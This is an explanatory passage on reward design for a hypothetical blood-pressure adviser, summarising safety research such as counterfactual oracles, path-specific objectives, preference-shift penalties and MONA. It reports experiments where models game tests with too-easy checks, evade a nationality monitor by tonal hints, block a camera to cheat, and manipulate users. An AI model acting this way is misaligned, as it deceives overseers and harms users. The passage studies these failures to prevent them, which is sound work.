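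Suppose a new user of a blood pressure adviser believes that tablets are poison. If the developer scores the advice by her opinion at the start, the adviser does best by agreeing with her. If the developer scores it by her opinion at the end, the adviser can score well by persuading her that high blood pressure is harmless. The developer could instead require the adviser to let her preferences and beliefs develop exactly as they would have without it. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, the best policy under this rule was to do nothing. They note that influencing people for the better may be the main reason to use some systems, such as therapy chatbots.

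### Scoring answers that nobody reads

An *oracle*, in AI safety research, is a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Chance decides whether to hide each answer. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast against it. If people see the answer, the oracle gets nothing. In symbols,

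reward = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't, F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a rule that rewards accurate forecasts, such as −(F − o)². The oracle's best answer is the average outcome in cases where nobody reads the answer.

In the invented blood pressure service, users would average 145 mmHg after six months without advice. Suppose the service uses an oracle to forecast each user's reading, hides one forecast in a hundred, and scores the oracle only on the hidden forecasts. If the users with hidden forecasts get no other advice, the oracle's best forecasts average 145. A forecast of 190 might frighten a user who reads it into taking her tablets, but it can't raise the oracle's score, because forecasts that users have read aren't scored.

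Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if investors saw a forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts that investors did not see. Its error on those fell to zero, but its forecasts remained wrong when investors saw them.

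That error would be acceptable in a health programme that wanted to estimate Y(0), the outcome without advice. But the same design can't learn which advice works:

| What the oracle recommends | Average reading if the user sees it (no reward) | Average reading if it is hidden (rewarded) |
|---|---|---|
| Take your tablets | 140 | 145 |
| Go for a daily walk | 143 | 145 |
| Eat more salt | 148 | 145 |

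All three recommendations get the same score, because nobody follows advice they haven't seen. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. A clinic could have a nurse assign treatments at random in those cases. But then the clinic would learn what works from a randomised trial, which still doesn't measure the effect of the adviser's own words.

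Hiding an answer also doesn't guarantee that the user goes without advice, because a patient who gets no answer from one app may well ask another chatbot. The paper warns against putting the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first would then be forecasting the effects of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which real users always get an answer, and answers go unread only in the system's planning model. The forecasts would then depend on how well that model represents people without advice.

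### Crediting only some causal paths

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an action only for effects that travel along permitted causal paths. For a blood pressure adviser, the paths from a message to the score include these:

| Path | Should it earn credit? |
|---|---|
| Message → accurate understanding → tablets → blood pressure → reading → score | Yes |
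| Message → false belief → tablets → blood pressure → reading → score | No |
| Message → when or how she measures → reading → score | No |
| Message → she leaves → no reading → score | No |

The developer first marks some variables as *delicate*, meaning they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Here these are users' false beliefs, their measuring habits and whether they leave. The developer then chooses a default action, such as sending no message, and credits each message with the result it would have produced if the delicate variables had been the same as under the default.

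Suppose a message that exaggerates a user's stroke risk lowers her blood pressure by 10 mmHg. Of that, 2 comes from reminding her about her tablets and 8 from the false belief. An honest message lowers it by 4. The exaggerated message does better on an ordinary score, which counts the whole reduction. A path-specific score excludes the part caused by the false belief, so the honest message scores 4 and the exaggerated one 2.

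The paper illustrates the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. When the researchers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long route.

They also used the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives, marking users' preferences as delicate. This slowed the change in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Swapping learners between environments also slowed the change at first, but eventually led to more of it. Interests still shifted under the new method, as they did even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users became keener on whatever they saw. The method removes the reward for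 an effect but does not necessarily prevent it, so an adviser trained this way could still frighten people with clumsy warnings.

The adviser might also have no incentive to correct users' fears. If the developer marks all of a user's beliefs about her health as delicate, the adviser gets no credit for correcting a false belief or for improving her health by helping her understand it accurately. To reward accurate understanding, the developer has to distinguish accurate beliefs from false ones, although either can lead her to take the same tablets.

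Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to draw the right causal diagram for a real setting or to observe a psychological state such as a belief, and that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice. They also note that, beyond effects within a single time step, experiments can't identify path-specific effects without further assumptions. A trial can show that six months of messages lowered blood pressure, but not how much of the fall would have remained without the false beliefs. Scoring a message as if a user who left had stayed is similarly difficult, because the service doesn't have the reading she would have given.

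### Penalising changes in what users want

A developer could instead penalise a system for changing its users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this on software that chooses which items to show people. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new system. They then judged what users chose by three equally weighted standards: the preferences users had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if shown random items, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

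The experiment used simulated users, so the researchers knew their true preferences:

| Value of users' choices, judged by | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total, before rounding | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The system without the penalty did better by the usual measure of engagement because it had moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The system with the penalty did much better by the other two standards.

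A real developer would have to rely on the learned model of users both to train the system and to judge it. Training this way without the penalty produced a manipulative system whose total the model estimated at 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36. The model's estimate was still higher for the penalised system, so it could have helped a developer choose between the two.

Suppose a user hates walking, but a blood pressure adviser encourages her until she comes to enjoy it. Every walk is still undesirable by her initial preferences, so the penalty discourages one of the best things the adviser could do for her. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because it treats any change as suspect unless it is on a short list of safe ones.

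The method could also miss the lie about strokes. It infers preferences from choices, using an assumed rule for how people choose. A woman who takes her tablets because she overestimates her risk still wants to avoid a stroke, as she always did. Her choices would be the same if the app had informed her honestly and she had decided the tablets were worthwhile.

### Approving each message in advance

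MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, leaves later outcomes out of training. An overseer rates how useful each step is likely to be, and the model is trained to maximise that rating plus any immediate reward. For a blood pressure adviser, doctors could rate each message by how much they expect it to help. Training would not use the reading taken six months later, so it would not reward the adviser for driving a user away next month or arranging a misleadingly low reading.

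*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested the method at Google DeepMind. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so easy that bad programs passed. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests it never saw.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then approved or rejected them from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for a teacher who was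 English than for one who was Welsh. With MONA, it did about as well as a model could without using nationality.

In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid could cheat by blocking a camera and collecting a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites published results in which an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. The agent trained with MONA never cheated, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

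These results depend on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model complete the loan decision and based approval on the outcome, the model went back to hinting at nationality. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera experiment with approval from trained classifiers. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough to cheat or to behave as intended.

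For a health adviser, MONA's main drawback is that the system can't discover useful advice that its overseers don't already believe in. If calls from a pharmacist work better than doctors expect, the system won't learn this in training. The developer could correct the doctors' ratings using each user's later blood pressure, but approval would then depend on outcomes again. As a slower compromise, doctors could revise their ratings after a randomised trial. They could then reject a message that succeeded by frightening people, if they noticed this.

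Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA also can't solve flattery within a single reply, and that the system still has an incentive to mislead its overseer. Carroll and colleagues give a reason not to rely on short-term rewards alone. In their example, a system optimised only for the next click chooses clickbait, while one optimised over a longer period avoids it because users lose trust. An alarming health message could similarly work today but lose the user's trust next month, and a system trained with MONA would avoid it only if the doctor rating the message foresaw that loss.

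### Rules that the score can't override

A developer can also take some decisions away from the learning system. A blood pressure app could send anyone with chest pain and a reading above 180 to emergency care, regardless of the effect on the app's average measured outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a broader limit, in which a *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of approved answers. The walking and tooth-brushing apps described earlier work much like this. But safe answers can be dangerous in combination, so they say the reward should cover only one answer at a time. "Rest and measure again in an hour" may be sensible advice once, but if given six times in a row, it could keep someone with a dangerous reading at home all day.

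The loan experiment shows that a system can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1, so the model was hardly ever caught mentioning nationality, yet nationality still affected its decisions. The model hinted at nationality instead. The penalty doesn't seem to have caused this, because the model still hinted when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded explicit mentions. A hard limit is stronger than a penalty, but a filter that blocked every explicit mention would have let the same hints through.

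Similarly, an adviser that scored higher when users stayed out of hospital could follow the emergency rule but rarely ask about chest pain. Training on heart emojis had the side effect of making Meta's chatbots ask fewer follow-up questions. The rule should therefore use information that the adviser doesn't control. The cuff could send every reading straight to separate emergency software that asks its own fixed questions about symptoms. This would protect users only in emergencies that the developer had listed. It wouldn't help a woman whose reading stays at 170 for months because the advice is poor.

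### Paying for the difference from a control group

The methods so far mostly change how a system learns or what it may recommend. An insurer usually can't inspect a company's training, but it can choose what to pay for. Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, analyse how that choice affects which patients a provider treats. Suppose a company can decide which of these groups, each with 100 people, to enrol:

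| Group | Mean without advice | Mean with advice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 130 | 133 | 3 higher |
| Moderate hypertension | 150 | 145 | 5 lower |
| Severe hypertension | 170 | 160 | 10 lower |

If the insurer pays for the lowest average reading, the company earns most by enrolling only the healthy group, although its advice makes them worse. If the insurer pays for the largest average effect, the company earns most by enrolling only the severe group, because adding the moderate group would reduce the average effect from 10 to 7.5. If the insurer pays for the total effect, the company earns most by enrolling everyone with hypertension and no one who is healthy.

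Wang and colleagues prove that paying for the total effect makes the provider's best choice the same as the patients', provided the payer has an unbiased estimate of how each kind of patient would do untreated. Their model leaves out the provider's costs. The result fails when the provider knows more about patients than the payer does. Suppose half the severe group would fall to 160 without advice, because they have just started a new drug, and the other half would rise to 180. An insurer that doesn't know about the drug expects 170 for everyone. The company could enrol only those on the new drug, do nothing, and earn credit for a fall of 10. The researchers found that using more of the known information about patients can make this problem worse.

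A randomised control group solves this problem if the insurer draws it from people the company has already chosen to enrol. People on the new drug would then appear in both groups. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest judging recommendations in a related way, by carrying out the one the system prefers and another picked at random, and rewarding the difference. An adviser could be tested this way while everyone still received advice, but the test wouldn't show whether either message was better than none.

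A control group still doesn't guarantee an accurate score. The invented service reported a mean of 138 for its remaining users. If an independent nurse measured everyone in a control group, their mean would be 145, so the score would be a fall of 7 instead of the 12 that the service reported. The five points that would have happened anyway have gone, but the true effect is still only 2. In general,

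difference in recorded means = treatment effect + (m₁ − m₀) + (s₁ − s₀),

where m is the measurement error in each group, s is the change in the mean caused by people leaving, and 1 and 0 stand for the groups with and without advice. For the service, this is −2 − 3 − 2 = −7. In the harmful version of the service, the advice raised blood pressure by 2 and flattering measurement took off 7, which gives 2 − 7 − 2 = −7. An insurer would pay both the same:

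| Change in blood pressure compared with the control group | Helpful service | Harmful service |
|---|---|---|
| Service measures its own users | −7 | −7 |
| The same nurse measures both groups | −4 | 0 |
| The nurse also measures everyone who left | −2 | +2 |

Measurement errors cancel only if they are the same in both groups, so the person who takes the readings shouldn't know who got the advice and should earn the same fee whatever the result. The adviser could still tell its users, but not the control group, to rest before the nurse arrives, so visits at short notice would be better. The groups may also lose people at different rates, because only the advised group receives messages that could annoy people into leaving. Calculating the score therefore requires tracing people who leave, as described earlier.

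A company that tests many versions may also pick one that did well by luck. Suppose it tests twenty useless versions, each against its own control group, with 900 people in every group. By chance alone, the best version would seem to lower blood pressure by about 1.3 mmHg. The insurer should therefore base payment on a new trial of the chosen version.

The insurer needs random assignment, a nurse and a way to find people who leave. These requirements are expensive, but much easier to meet than those of a path-specific objective, for which the insurer would have to know why people took their tablets.

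### Measures the developer doesn't know about

For the same reason, the developer would get full credit for the lie about strokes under a comparison with a control group. The insurer could look for such harms by measuring something outside the score, without telling the developer what it is. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, separate tests served this purpose and exposed the bad programs.

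For a blood pressure adviser, the insurer could ask a random sample from each group to estimate their own chance of a stroke in the next year. Suppose the true figure is about 1%, and the control group's average answer is 3%. If the average among the adviser's users is 20%, something is wrong, however good their readings are. Like a path-specific objective, this check requires measuring beliefs, but a survey average is enough to reveal a problem. The insurer doesn't have to work out how each belief affected each reading.

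Users should know that someone may survey them and why, even if the developer doesn't know the questions. The questions won't stay secret for long. Once an insurer withholds a payment because of users' answers about strokes, companies will start selecting versions by those answers too. The insurer could draw its questions from a large set and change them every year, but it would still find only the harms it thought to ask about.

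It could also miss harm to a small group, because a false belief held by 2% of users would barely change the average answer. Besides the average, the insurer would have to look at the most extreme answers and interview the people who gave them.
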